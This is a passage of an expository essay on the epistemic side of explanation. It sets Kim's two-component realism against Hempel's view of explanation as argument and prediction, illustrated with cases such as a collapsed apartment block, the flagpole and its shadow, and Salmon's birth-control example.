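# The Epistemic Side of Explanation: Questions, Reasons for Belief and Understanding

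## What an explanation consists of

Philosophers use the word "explanation" mainly for an account of why something happened or why something is the case. The impact of a large asteroid explains the extinction of the dinosaurs, and a speeding driver and ice on the road explain a traffic accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives both examples and also lists uses that theorists of scientific explanation leave aside, such as explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie. An account can be accurate and still explain nothing in this sense. A bird guidebook, for example, correctly describes how a species looks but doesn't tell a biologist why it looks or behaves that way.

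According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, most people, including philosophers, think that explaining an event means identifying its cause. On this view, an explanation involves both a cause, which is part of the world, and a person who identifies it. Metaphysics, the study of what exists and how it is connected, deals with causes, and epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasons for belief, deals with what people gain by identifying them. Philosophers have discussed explanation since before Socrates, but the modern debate began with papers that the German-born philosopher of science Carl Hempel published from 1942 onwards, including one with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. Much of that debate concerns how the metaphysical and epistemic sides of explanation are related.

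### One collapse, several things

Suppose an earthquake shakes a town and an empty apartment block collapses. A structural engineer inspects the rubble and writes in her report, "The block collapsed because the earthquake shook it." She adds some pages about brick walls and later goes through the whole report with the owners of the flats.

The example begins with two events, the earthquake and the collapse. Each happened at a particular time and place, and neither can be true or false. The earthquake caused the collapse, and this causal relation would have held even if no engineer had ever come.

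The engineer's sentence is a different kind of thing. It is true but could have been false, and she can translate, copy or delete it without affecting the bricks. Her talk in the evening is a further event, with a speaker and an audience, and it can go well or badly regardless of the sentence's merits.

English speakers apply "explanation" to the relation (or to the cause that stands in it), to the sentence and to the talk. Carl Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, separated these uses with an example from neuroscience, the action potential, a brief electrical signal that travels along a nerve cell. A teacher called Jon explains the action potential to a class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane also explains it, and so does the mathematical model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built to describe it. Craver's combined sentence,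 "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential", is odd because "explain" means describing the signal in Jon's case and producing it in the ions' case.

The test shows little more than that the English verb has more than one use. Craver himself points out that the German verb *erklären* lacks this ambiguity, because it contains the idea of making something clear and so suggests the talk or the text. The list of uses also doesn't settle which of them matters most. Angela Potochnik starts from much the same list in *Scientific Explanation*. In her example, the saturation of the water, a chemist speaking to an audience, and a graph of solubility can each be said to explain why salt lies undissolved at the bottom of a beaker. Craver gives priority to the state of the water, but Potochnik thinks a theory of explanation that puts the audience second has gone wrong.

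Keeping the uses apart makes it easier to say why an explanation fails. Craver imagines Jon telling his class that black holes inside the cell produce the nerve signal. The students follow him, remember it and repeat it in the exam. The communication succeeds, but the statement is false because nothing in the cell corresponds to it. Jon might instead give an accurate lecture that assumes too much background and confuses everybody, or one that is accurate and well pitched to students who are thinking about their evening plans. In both cases the causes are real and the statements about them are true, but none of the students learns why nerve cells fire.

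### Explanandum and explanans

Two Latin terms recur throughout the literature. The *explanandum* is the thing that needs explaining, here the collapse, and the *explanans* is whatever explains it, here the earthquake. Hempel and Oppenheim, who brought the pair into the modern debate, used both terms for pieces of language. Their explanandum was a sentence "describing the phenomenon to be explained", and their explanans was the class of sentences that account for it. Later writers often use the same words for the things the sentences describe. In *Metaphysical Explanation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, the explanans is the fact that does the explaining. The context usually makes clear whether an author means the event or the sentence.

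The difference matters because one event can have many descriptions, and what would explain it can change with the description. Potochnik's example is vampire bats, which return from a night's hunting and regurgitate blood for bats in their group that found none. One biologist may ask why the bats share food. The answer will concern evolution, and how a habit that leaves the giver with less food could spread. Another may ask why the bats regurgitate blood, and that answer will concern their anatomy and digestion. Both questions are about the same behavior, but answering one does not answer the other.

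Philosophers have a pair of terms for this kind of sensitivity to description, and an example from astronomy introduces them best. "The morning star" and "the evening star" are two names for one object, the planet Venus, which appears before sunrise at some times of the year and after sunset at others. Take the sentence "The morning star is larger than Mars." It is true, and it stays true when "the evening star" takes the place of "the morning star", because the size of a planet does not depend on what anyone calls it. A context of this kind is *extensional*: what holds of a thing in it holds however one describes the thing. Now take "Ruth believes that the morning star is a planet." Ruth may believe this and also believe that the evening star is a distant sun, since nobody has told her that they are the same. Swap the names and a truth may become a falsehood. A context like this is *intensional*.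 (The word has an *s* in the middle and has nothing to do with doing something on purpose.)

On the usual view, causation is extensional, meaning that whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them. Suppose that the earthquake that made the block collapse also woke the mayor. Then it is true that the event that woke the mayor caused the block to collapse. But this is almost useless as an answer to why the block collapsed, because a reader who knew nothing else about the night would not learn from it that the ground had moved. So, unlike causation, the relation people have in mind when they say that one thing *explains* another seems to depend on how they describe the things.

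The English philosopher P. F. Strawson (1992) contrasted causation with explanation. People sometimes presume, or are said to presume, that causality is a natural relation, one that holds between particular events in the world, as succession in time does. Explaining is also a relation, but "an intellectual or rational or intensional relation", and it holds between facts or truths, which have no place or time. Strawson still tied explanation to a natural fact about human beings. When someone comes to know one truth, this tends, in the light of other things the person knows, to make them understand why another truth holds. For example, someone who knows a little about brick walls hears that the ground shook and understands why the block fell, whereas the shaking would have caused the fall whether or not anyone understood it.

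Not everyone accepts the division. Strawson himself records the objection that facts are part of the natural world, a broad class that includes events and conditions. On that view, explaining might also be a relation in the natural world. He also thought that ordinary speech gives little help, because phrases like "due to" and "responsible for" can express either relation. A speaker who says that the collapse was due to the earthquake has usually had no reason to decide which one she means.

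### Knowing that, knowing why and understanding

If explaining has to do with what happens in people's minds, the next question is what they gain from it. A woman who owns a flat in the block comes home from a journey and finds a heap of bricks. She knows *that* the block has collapsed, but not yet *why*.

Hearing about the other event, the earthquake, may not be enough for her to know why. Stephen Grimm gives an example in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A father knows that his son has broken out in hives and can hardly breathe, and that the boy has just eaten some peanuts. But he has never heard of peanut allergy, so he does not know that the boy is ill *because of* the peanuts. To know why is to have this further piece of knowledge, about the relation between the two events. Grimm traces the idea back at least to Aristotle, and cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's claim that the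 step to understanding why takes "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes".

Lipton's formula treats knowing why and understanding why as the same achievement. The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard has a well-known case against this, which Grimm retells using his own family. A house burns down while the family is out. The small son asks the fire chief why, the chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes it. His source is reliable and his belief is true, so he seems to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard finds it implausible that he *understands* why the house burned down.

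If the boy has so little grasp of wiring that he hardly knows what he is agreeing to, then perhaps he does not know why the house burned down either, and the case no longer shows a gap between knowing why and understanding why. Grimm raises this doubt, but his main reply is that there is a fuller way of knowing a cause than accepting a true sentence about it, and that someone who knows the cause in that way does understand. Even if he is right, being able to repeat a correct statement of the cause is not enough for understanding. The flat owner who has only heard the word "earthquake" is nearly in the boy's position. She is in a better position once the engineer has shown her how the walls swayed and came away from the floors.

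A person can know that it is raining just by looking, while knowing almost nothing about why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), typically involves connections, even in simple cases: people understand why the coffee spilled by linking the spill to the knee that jogged the table. The same entry distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. A townsman who blames the collapse on a curse may feel that he understands it when he doesn't.

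English also has a looser use of "understand", which can be confused with explanatory understanding, the kind that goes with knowing why. Someone who wrongly thought that the block was still standing, and then learns that it has gone, now has a better understanding of how things are in the town. *Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* calls this the knowledge-based sense and distinguishes it from explanatory understanding, since any new piece of knowledge can provide understanding in this sense, including the knowledge that something has no explanation.

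### What explaining adds

The engineer's visit changed what some people knew, and perhaps what they understood, but it did not change the relation between the earthquake and the collapse. That causal relation exists whether or not anyone knows of it, so theorists disagree about what explaining adds and whether that addition is part of what an explanation is.

Explanations of every kind seem to involve both the world and people's thought and talk about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on metaphysical explanation. On Jaegwon Kim's account, an explanation involves both an objective relation, such as causation, and a gain in somebody's knowledge. Other philosophers emphasize either the world or people's knowledge. Laura Franklin-Hall's *The Meta-Explanatory Question* separates out the few who analyse particular acts of explaining something to someone, and divides the rest between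 an "epistemic" and an "ontic" view. On the epistemic view, an explanation is a representation of what happened, such as a statement, an argument or a model, and its contribution to people's knowledge or understanding is part of its nature. On the ontic view, explanations are the facts, causes or mechanisms themselves, which Wesley Salmon said exist whether or not anyone discovers them, so what people learn from them is a separate matter.

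On the ontic view, then, the cause was already the explanation at four in the morning. On the epistemic view, the explanation came only with the engineer's report, or at least with the possibility of one, since some philosophers who hold this view think of an explanation as an ideal text that nobody ever needs to write.

"Epistemic" has another use in this literature, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an epistemic reading of an explanation is one on which the things it mentions need not exist and its only purpose is to put experience in order. The epistemic answer to the question about the town does not require that view. One can hold, as Kim did, that the earthquake and its effect on the walls are real and that nobody has explained the collapse until somebody is in a position to know why it happened.

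## Kim's two components: an objective relation and a gain in knowledge

Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-born American philosopher of mind, compared explanation with knowledge in his 1988 paper "Explanatory Realism, Causal Realism, and Explanatory Exclusion". Knowledge depends partly on how the world is, because nobody can know something false. But a person who believes something true without good reason does not know it. Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, summarizes Kim's view that an explanation likewise has a metaphysical component, which requires it to refer correctly to an objective relation, and an epistemic component, which requires it to be illuminating.

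### The relation between the events

Kim uses capital letters for statements and small letters for events. Let *E* be the statement "The block collapsed" and *e* the collapse itself. Let *C* be the statement "An earthquake shook the block" and *c* the earthquake. According to Kim's explanatory realism, *C* and *E* are related as explanans and explanandum because *c* bears to *e* "some determinate objective relation R". In the case of the block, R is causation. In 1988 Kim thought it obvious that causation was at least an important case of R, but he left open whether it was the only one.

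This gives explanations a standard of correctness that does not depend on the audience. The engineer's explanation is correct because the earthquake did cause the collapse, just as her belief that the ground shook is true because the ground did shake. Kim adds that explanations can depict the relation more or less accurately.

For *C* to explain *E*, it is not enough that both are true. Suppose that, in the example of the boy who broke out in hives after eating peanuts, the father knows all about peanut allergy and concludes that the peanuts explain the hives. But his son isn't allergic to peanuts, and the hives came from a wasp sting. The boy did eat peanuts and did break out in hives, and established medical knowledge links the two. Still, the peanuts do not explain the hives, and a realist can say that this is because eating them did not cause the reaction.

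Kim calls the opposite view explanatory irrealism. An irrealist thinks that *C* can explain *E* without any such relation between the events. On this view, explanation depends on how the statements fit together within a body of beliefs, for instance whether *E* follows logically from *C* and other things people accept. Irrealists can accept that earthquakes exist and knock down buildings, and deny only that explanation rests on facts of that kind.

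Hempel is an irrealist by this definition, although he insisted that the statements in an explanation be true. For him, an explanation is an argument with *E* as its conclusion and at least one law of nature among its premises. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the statements are related, and Hempel's conditions do not require *c* to have affected *e*. Michael Friedman's 1974 proposal, that science explains by reducing the number of things people have to accept as ultimate, is in a similar position if one measures the reduction by counting statements.

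Norman Malcolm, Kim's main target in a 1989 companion paper, saw a "logical difference" between explaining what people do by their intentions and explaining it by their nerves and muscles. Suppose Socrates drank the poison because he wanted to honor the laws, and this desire explains his drinking because of a conceptual link between wanting and acting. A realist will ask what relation in the world connects the desire with the drinking. Someone who denies that the relation is causation has to name another one or accept irrealism about such explanations.

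Kim's main argument for realism starts from realism about causation. Most people think that causes produce their effects whether or not anyone notices, and they look for causes when they want explanations. If explaining were only a matter of how statements fit together, it would be hard to see why causes should matter so much to it. Defining a cause as whatever a good explanation mentions would account for the connection, but it would make causation depend on explanation, and therefore on us. Kim had criticized that approach in 1981.

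An irrealist can answer that people value causal information because they can use it to predict and control things, which may be enough to make it illuminating. This accounts for the interest in causes without making them part of what explanation is. But it doesn't help with the wasp sting, where the father has a causal story that satisfies him and would be useful if it were true. An irrealist who replies that only true causal stories explain has made the objective relation part of explanation again.

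### The gain in knowledge

Kim held that explaining belongs with knowledge and not with the things known. Having an explanation is an accomplishment, as knowing something is. Needing one is an epistemically imperfect state, which people try to get out of by looking for explanations. The owner who comes home to a heap of bricks is in this state because of a gap in their knowledge, not because anything is missing from the bricks or the earthquake.

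Grimm (2008), in *Explanatory Inquiry and the Need for Explanation*, describes puzzlement as the starting point and asks why only some situations puzzle us. A heap of bricks is puzzling where a block of flats stood last week, but not in a builder's yard. If the defect Kim has in mind is a gap in knowledge, though, it can't quite be puzzlement. The townsman who blames a curse lacks an explanation, but he isn't puzzled and doesn't feel he needs one.

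The epistemic component plays a role in explanation like that of justification in knowledge. Someone who correctly guesses that it is raining in Lima does not know that it is, and epistemologists usually say that he lacks justification. Similarly, the earthquake can have caused the collapse without the owner having any explanation of it, so something more has to be true of her. Kim calls the further conditions "internal", meaning that they concern what the person knows or believes and how those things fit together. He does not specify them.

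Whatever the epistemic conditions on explanation are, they have to take account of who is listening. Moore imagines an old man called Wallace, who grew up with vinyl records and asks his granddaughter Suzie why she is listening so intently to her ear buds. She replies that she has downloaded the latest digital file from Coldplay. In Moore's terms her explanation is metaphysically complete, because it describes every part of the cause. But Wallace doesn't know what downloading or a digital file is, so her answer doesn't help him understand. He would have understood at once if she had said that she'd bought the new Coldplay record, even though the cause is the same in both answers.

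Kim did write that having an explanation is "a matter of knowing a certain proposition to be true", and he thought that this followed from realism. Grimm calls this the propositional model. On this model, the owner has an explanation once she knows that the block collapsed because the earthquake shook it. Perhaps, then, the epistemic component is just believing the right causal statement on good grounds, and a theory of justification could supply the missing conditions.

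This reading makes the gain in knowledge small. Pritchard's boy meets the condition just by taking the fire chief's word about the faulty wiring. Grimm compares him with someone who learns from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293. She knows a truth that could not have been otherwise, and someone she trusts can even tell her that it could not have been otherwise. But she has still not seen for herself that it has to be so, and being told more truths of the same kind won't make her see it. Grimm defends a fuller way of knowing a cause, in which a person sees, in this same way, how one thing depends on another.

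If he is right, realism does not entail the propositional model, since it leaves open how a person has to grasp the relation. Kim could then give up the model and keep realism, but he would have to say much more about the internal conditions.

### Dependence without causation

In *Explanatory knowledge and metaphysical dependence* (1994), Kim returned to the question of what people know when they know an explanation. The owner may already know that there was an earthquake and that the block collapsed. An irrealist can say that when she learns that the earthquake explains the collapse, she sees a logical connection between things she already knew. Kim says that she learns a further fact about the world, namely that the collapse depended on the earthquake.

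"Dependence" is wider than "causation", and Kim had argued long before that one event can depend on another without being caused by it. His example, in a 1974 paper, was Xanthippe, the wife of Socrates. When Socrates died in prison, Xanthippe became a widow. She was a widow because he had died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way that poison causes death. No process ran from the prison to wherever she was, and she would have become a widow at the same moment even on the far side of the earth.

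Many other explanations don't seem to involve causation. Wieland and Weber (2010) cite the 1994 paper for the idea that facts about parts explain facts about the whole. A wall weighs two tons because of what its bricks and mortar weigh, but the bricks don't first have a weight and then act on the wall. In a more abstract example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates exists.

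Kim describes dependence as objective, asymmetric and transitive. Asymmetry means that dependence runs in one direction. Xanthippe's being a widow depends on Socrates' death, but not the other way round. Transitivity means that if the fall of the roof depended on the walls coming away from the floors, which depended on the shaking, then the fall of the roof depended on the shaking. The asymmetry gives the realist an advantage over anyone who defines explanation in purely logical terms, because two statements can each follow from the other, but we don't normally accept that two facts explain each other.

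One relation on the list, supervenience, proved problematic. The encyclopedia entry *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)* describes Kim's position as realism combined with pluralism, because he allowed explanations that rest on non-causal relations such as supervenience. One set of properties *supervenes* on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. If the beauty of paintings supervenes on how their paint is arranged, then two paintings with exactly the same arrangement are equally beautiful. But this is only a pattern of variation, and it leaves open whether the arrangement makes the paintings beautiful or something else accounts for the pattern. Kim came to think that supervenience by itself explains nothing, and that an explanation must also state which properties depend on which.

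Kim also used dependence to account for the way good explanations simplify, which is central to theories like Friedman's. Suppose the earthquake that brought down the block also cracked a thousand chimneys. Someone who learns that all this damage depended on one shock has to take only one event as given, instead of more than a thousand unconnected ones. On Kim's account, people can simplify their picture of the world because many things in it depend on a few others. Some critics reply that not every good explanation reports a dependence relation, and give explanations by analogy as one example.

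### Three true sentences about a collapse

Enlarging the family of relations does not help with a problem that the philosopher Ausonio Marras raised for Kim in 1998. Consider three sentences:

- The earthquake caused the collapse.
- The event reported on page 5 caused the collapse.
- The event that caused the collapse caused the collapse.

Suppose that the earthquake is the event reported on page 5 of the local newspaper. Then all three sentences are true. Causation is extensional, so they all describe the same relation between the same two events. But only the sentence that mentions the earthquake explains why the block fell.

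The page 5 sentence can still help some readers. A reader with the newspaper can turn to page 5, find out about the earthquake and work out the rest. Her explanation then comes from the newspaper and from what she knows about buildings, while the sentence only tells her where to look. The trouble is that the sentence describes the cause by the page it was reported on, and nothing anyone knows about falling buildings has to do with page numbers.

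The circular sentence is worse, because further reading will not help. The owner could have written it as soon as she saw the bricks, if she assumed the collapse had a single cause. At most, it would correct someone who thought the collapse had no cause.

Examples of this kind go back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In 1963 he imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It follows that the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. Davidson wanted to show that a causal statement can be true even when nobody could find a law of nature in its wording. Marras used the same feature of causal statements against Kim. If explaining were only a matter of reporting a real causal relation, the three sentences would explain equally well. Kim cannot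 dismiss the difference in how well they explain, because he agrees that explanations should remedy a defect in what people know.

One remedy is to require every explanation to have the form "*c*'s being F explains *e*'s being G", where F and G are properties of the two events. The explainer then has to state which feature of the cause accounts for which feature of the effect, and sentences that were true but unhelpful become false or obviously empty. "The event's being a violent shaking of the ground explains its effect's being the fall of a brick building" is a clumsy sentence but a plausible explanation. "The event's being reported on page 5 explains its effect's being the fall of a brick building" is plainly false, since the building would have fallen even if the newspaper had not reported the event. In the circular case, F becomes "a cause of the collapse", so the explanation is obviously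 empty.

Kim could have drawn something like this from his own theory of events, which takes an event to be an object's having a property at a time. Shaking is the property that makes the earthquake the event it is, while getting into the newspaper is something that happened to be true of it later. Part of what looked like sensitivity to words would then be sensitivity to properties, which are as much a part of the world as events are.

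What a person gains from an explanation depends on how she can think of the property it cites, as well as on which property it is. Moore imagines a colony of scientists in the year 2500 who use only scientific vocabulary. They speak of H₂O in the lakes and in the rain, and after a generation nobody remembers the word "water". When a visitor from Earth remarks that they must have plenty of water to make the grass grow, the colonists have no idea what she is talking about. On the usual view, being water and being H₂O are one property, so the visitor and the colonists can cite the same property and still fail to explain anything to each other.

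### Counting explanations

Kim could reply to Marras by appealing to his view of when two explanations are the same. He held that the content of an explanation consisting of statements *C* and *E* is that the events *c* and *e* stand in the relation R. Two pairs of statements that report the same relation between the same events therefore give the same explanation. Philosophers call this an extensional way of individuating explanations. On this view, the three sentences about the collapse give one explanation in three wordings.

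The view appealed to Kim in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a person's fear is identical with activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in reacting to danger. Then "Fear raised her heart rate" and "Activity in her amygdala raised her heart rate" give the same explanation, so they can't compete under Kim's principle that an event has at most one complete and independent explanation.

Marras objected that if the circular sentence and the earthquake sentence give the same explanation, then anyone who has one has the other. Before she has spoken to anybody, the owner is sure that the event that caused the collapse caused the collapse, so on Kim's account she already has the explanation that the engineer is about to give her. But she doesn't know that there was an earthquake, and on Kim's own description she still needs an explanation.

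The trouble comes from combining Kim's claim that having an explanation is knowing a proposition to be true with his claim that the content of an explanation is simply that these two events stand in this relation. If he lets propositions differ whenever their descriptions differ, the owner knows the circular proposition without knowing the one about the earthquake, but then there are two explanations to have. If he keeps to a single explanation, he has to say that to have it, the owner must know that the relation holds and know this under a description that connects with other things she knows. Only the internal conditions would then distinguish the engineer's report from the empty sentence, and Kim has not stated them.

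Kim's own comparison of explanation with knowledge is a reason against counting explanations extensionally. Ruth can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although the same fact about Venus makes both claims true. If explanation resembles knowledge, she should also be able to have an explanation that describes a cause one way without having the one that describes the same cause another way.

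Realism also doesn't require Kim to count explanations this way. Moore reports the philosopher Sophie Gibb's point that two different statements describing *c* can each explain *E* in virtue of the same relation between *c* and *e*. One relation can therefore underlie several explanations, just as one fact can make several beliefs true. To get from realism to a single explanation, Kim needs the stronger claim that the relation is the whole content of what the explainer puts forward. Moore also notes that Kim sometimes blurred the difference between *c* and *C* because he assumed that an explanation would closely resemble the actual cause. That assumption is much easier to make about the earthquake sentence than about page 5.

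The alternative is to count explanations intensionally, so that two statements give the same explanation only if they have the same meaning. Moore calls this the most common method and credits Davidson with pioneering it and Marras with popularizing it. By this method, the engineer's report and a faithful German translation give the same explanation, while the three sentences about the collapse give different ones.

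This method has the opposite fault. Moore considers a bull that charges because of the redness of a cape. (Real bulls respond to the movement, but that doesn't affect the argument.) One could also cite the cape's being red or green, its having the causally relevant property, or its being Sandra's favorite color. These all differ in meaning, and more are easy to invent. If each counts as an explanation, the bull's charge has indefinitely many explanations. The sentence about Sandra may differ in meaning from the sentence about redness, but that doesn't show that it is a bad explanation.

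Marras accepts that an explanation must also have a metaphysical component, so he and Kim agree that it needs both an objective relation and a gain in knowledge for somebody. They disagree about which of the two determines whether explanations are the same. The earthquake sentence and the circular sentence are not interchangeable for a person who wants to know why the block fell, and a way of counting explanations that treats them as one has to account for this difference in some other way.

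### Presents from Santa Claus

The sentences about the collapse suggest that an objective relation can hold without any gain in understanding. Moore also describes the reverse case. A small boy called Timmy explains the presents under the tree by saying that Santa Claus brought them. This satisfies him and his friends, and it fits much of what else they believe about chimneys, reindeer and Christmas. But Santa Claus doesn't exist, so he can't have caused the presents to be there. Moore takes this to count against a fully intensional model, on which explanation is entirely epistemic, because such a model implies that Timmy has a full explanation, and he doesn't.

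Timmy's case counts against the view that satisfying an audience is enough for explanation, but it does less damage to Hempel. He required the statements in an explanation to be true, and "Santa Claus brought the presents" is false, so he can reject Timmy's explanation without mentioning any relation between events. The father who blames peanuts for his son's hives is a harder case for him. If the father had good but misleading evidence of an allergy, such as an old, mistaken test result, his error would lie partly in a false belief about the boy. But suppose the test was right, and a wasp sting produced the hives a minute before the peanuts could have had any effect. It can also be true that children with a peanut allergy break out in hives when they eat peanuts. The father's premises are then all true and his conclusion follows from them, but his explanation is still wrong, and only the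 missing causal relation can account for that.

In both theories, one component can be present without the other. Timmy is like someone with a justified but false belief, because he heard about Santa Claus from his parents, whom he has every reason to trust. The owner who knows only the page 5 sentence is in the opposite position, closer to that of the man who guessed right about the rain in Lima.

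The comparison also suggests a case that Kim's two components do not cover. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who have justified beliefs that are true only by luck, and most epistemologists agree that such people do not have knowledge. Something similar can happen with explanation. The boy whose house burned down could believe the fire chief but imagine that faulty wires release small hot animals that eat the walls. He would be right that the wiring caused the fire, and he would consider himself fully enlightened about how it happened. Both components seem to be present, but his enlightenment depends on animals that do not exist. The conditions that Kim called internal therefore cannot all be internal. At least one of them has to connect what a person finds illuminating with how the events were actually related.

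## Explanation as a reason to expect the event

Kim did not say what a person has to know or believe to have an explanation. More than twenty years earlier, Hempel had proposed in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that an explanation is an argument whose premises give good reason to believe that the event occurred. On this view, the owner of the flat has an explanation once she knows things from which she could have worked out that the block would fall.

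Hempel distinguished two kinds of request that "why" can introduce. Someone who asks why the television equipment on a space probe failed is asking an explanation-seeking question, which takes the failure for granted. But if a dinner guest remarks that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music and his neighbor asks "Why?", she wants grounds for believing the remark, and may suspect that it is false. Hempel called this a reason-seeking or epistemic question. He held that any adequate answer to an explanation-seeking question is also a potential answer to the matching epistemic one. An explanation of why the equipment failed, for example, could convince somebody who had not heard about the failure that it happened.

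### Two forms of argument

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, worked through a small puzzle. Somebody plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the column drops for a moment before it shoots up. Set out as an argument, the explanation runs:

- Condition: The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- Condition: Somebody plunged it into hot water.
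- Law: Glass and mercury expand when they get hotter, and mercury expands more.
- Law: Glass conducts heat slowly.
- Conclusion: The mercury first dropped and then rose.

The glass tube warms first and widens, so the mercury has more room and the column sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did, and the column rises. In general, statements of conditions C₁, C₂ and so on, together with laws L₁, L₂ and so on, entail the explanandum E. Hempel called this deductive-nomological explanation, after *nomos*, the Greek word for law. The premises must be true and testable, and the argument must be invalid without its laws.

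The last requirement rules out valid arguments that explain nothing. If some soap bubbles first grew and then shrank, it follows that they first grew, but this does not explain why they grew. A true generalization is not always enough either. Suppose that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. It follows that Harry Smith, who sat on the board, was bald, but his membership does not explain his baldness. Unlike this generalization, a law also covers cases that never arose. A gas that nobody heated would have expanded if somebody had heated it at constant pressure, but a man with a full head of hair would not have gone bald by joining the board.

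Many laws only give probabilities, and for these Hempel had a second form:

- Law: The probability that a case of F is also a case of G is r.
- Condition: This is a case of F.
- Conclusion, with strength r: This is also a case of G.

Suppose an urn holds 999 white balls and one black one, and somebody draws a white ball. The probability of drawing white is 0.999, and this was a draw from the urn. These premises support the conclusion "The ball is white" with strength r = 0.999. Similarly, we can explain John Jones's recovery from a streptococcus infection by saying that he took penicillin and that nearly everyone with such an infection who takes it recovers. Hempel required r to be close to 1 but set no minimum, since any particular figure would be arbitrary.

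The strength of the argument measures how well its premises support its conclusion. Jones either recovered or did not, and his recovery is "almost certain" only relative to some body of information. Relative to other true information, it may be very unlikely. Hempel imagined someone explaining a warm, sunny 27 November in Stanford by pointing out that 95 percent of November days there are warm and sunny. But the day before was cold and rainy, and only 20 percent of days that follow such a day are warm and sunny. So another argument with true premises supports the opposite conclusion, that 27 November was not warm and sunny, with a strength of 0.8. Deductive arguments cannot conflict like this, because true premises never entail contradictory conclusions.

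To deal with the conflict, Hempel added a "requirement of maximal specificity". Roughly, the explainer must use the probability for the narrowest class to which the case belongs, given everything that people accept at the time, unless narrowing the class makes no difference to the probability. Once it is common knowledge that it rained on the 26th, the explainer can no longer use the figure of 95 percent. Hempel accepted that, as a result, a statistical explanation counts as an explanation only relative to a state of knowledge, whereas a deductive explanation can be true whether or not anybody knows it.

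### Explanation as late prediction

If the premises of an explanation support E, someone who had known them in time could have predicted the event. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what people know first. People explain an event when they know it has occurred and then look for the premises, and they predict it when they have the premises and derive E before it occurs.

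This standard is strict. A newspaper may say that a car overturned because a tire blew out at high speed, but Hempel and Oppenheim counted this explanation as incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. "The block collapsed because the earthquake shook it" is likewise incomplete if similar shaking leaves many blocks standing. The engineer's pages about brick walls supply some of the missing information.

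In 1965 Hempel split the thesis into two claims, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first and left the second open. He argued that if some information gives no good grounds for believing that an event occurred, nobody who hears it is entitled to say, "That explains it."

Hempel's account makes explanation entirely epistemic. For Kim, an explainer reports a relation between two events, and the report also improves what someone knows. For Hempel, the explanans supports E in the same way that evidence supports a claim. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, recounts that Alberto Coffa classified Hempel's view as epistemic because the number r measures how strongly a person with the explanans as premises should expect the event.

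### The flagpole and its shadow

A flagpole 10 meters high stands on level ground with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, and its shadow is about 17.3 meters long. Because light travels in straight lines, the height of the pole and the angle of the sun entail the length of the shadow. The length of the shadow and the angle of the sun also entail the height of the pole, and a surveyor could calculate it that way. Both arguments meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for explanation, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 meters high. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger and attributes the difference to the fact that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around.

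The flagpole example shows that a sound argument from laws is not always an explanation, so not every adequate prediction could serve as one. It does not refute the claim that every adequate explanation gives reason to expect the event, because explaining the shadow by the pole does give reason to expect the shadow.

An obvious repair is to require the conditions in the explanans to come before the event. That would exclude "explaining" a lunar eclipse by the positions of the earth, sun and moon a week later, from which astronomers can also deduce it. It would not exclude explaining a storm by the earlier fall of a barometer, which gives good reason to expect the storm but does not explain it, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Hempel rejected the repair because he was not convinced that later events can never explain earlier ones. For example, physicists can deduce that light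 passed through a certain point from the premises that it went from A to B and that light takes the quickest path, even though it reached B after passing that point.

Hempel's own example of the problem was a pendulum 100 centimeters long, which takes two seconds to complete a swing. The law connecting length and period lets anyone calculate either from the other. Hempel suggested that people say the length explains the period because they can change the length at will and the period then changes too. But they can also change the period at will, by changing the length. He concluded that common sense provides no clear grounds for preferring one direction of explanation.

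The reply works only because Hempel assumes that the pendulum stays where it is. Moving it to the moon, where gravity is weaker, would change its period but not its length. In a given place, however, nobody can change the length without changing the period. This asymmetry is in the pendulum and its surroundings, although Bas van Fraassen later attributed such asymmetries to the interests of the person asking.

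### The man who takes birth control pills

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, imagined a man called John Jones who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so John Jones did not become pregnant. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the generalization would have held for any other man who had taken the pills, but the pills have nothing to do with why Jones did not become pregnant. Henry Kyburg had a similar example, in which a sample of table salt dissolves in water after someone has cast a "dissolving spell" on it, as all samples under the spell do.

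The same problem arises with probabilities. Almost all colds clear up within a week of a dose of vitamin C, but Salmon understood from controlled tests that just as many clear up without it. The requirement of maximal specificity does not exclude this case, because it only rules out a class that is too wide, where a narrower one has a different probability, and the class of people with colds who take vitamin C is too narrow.

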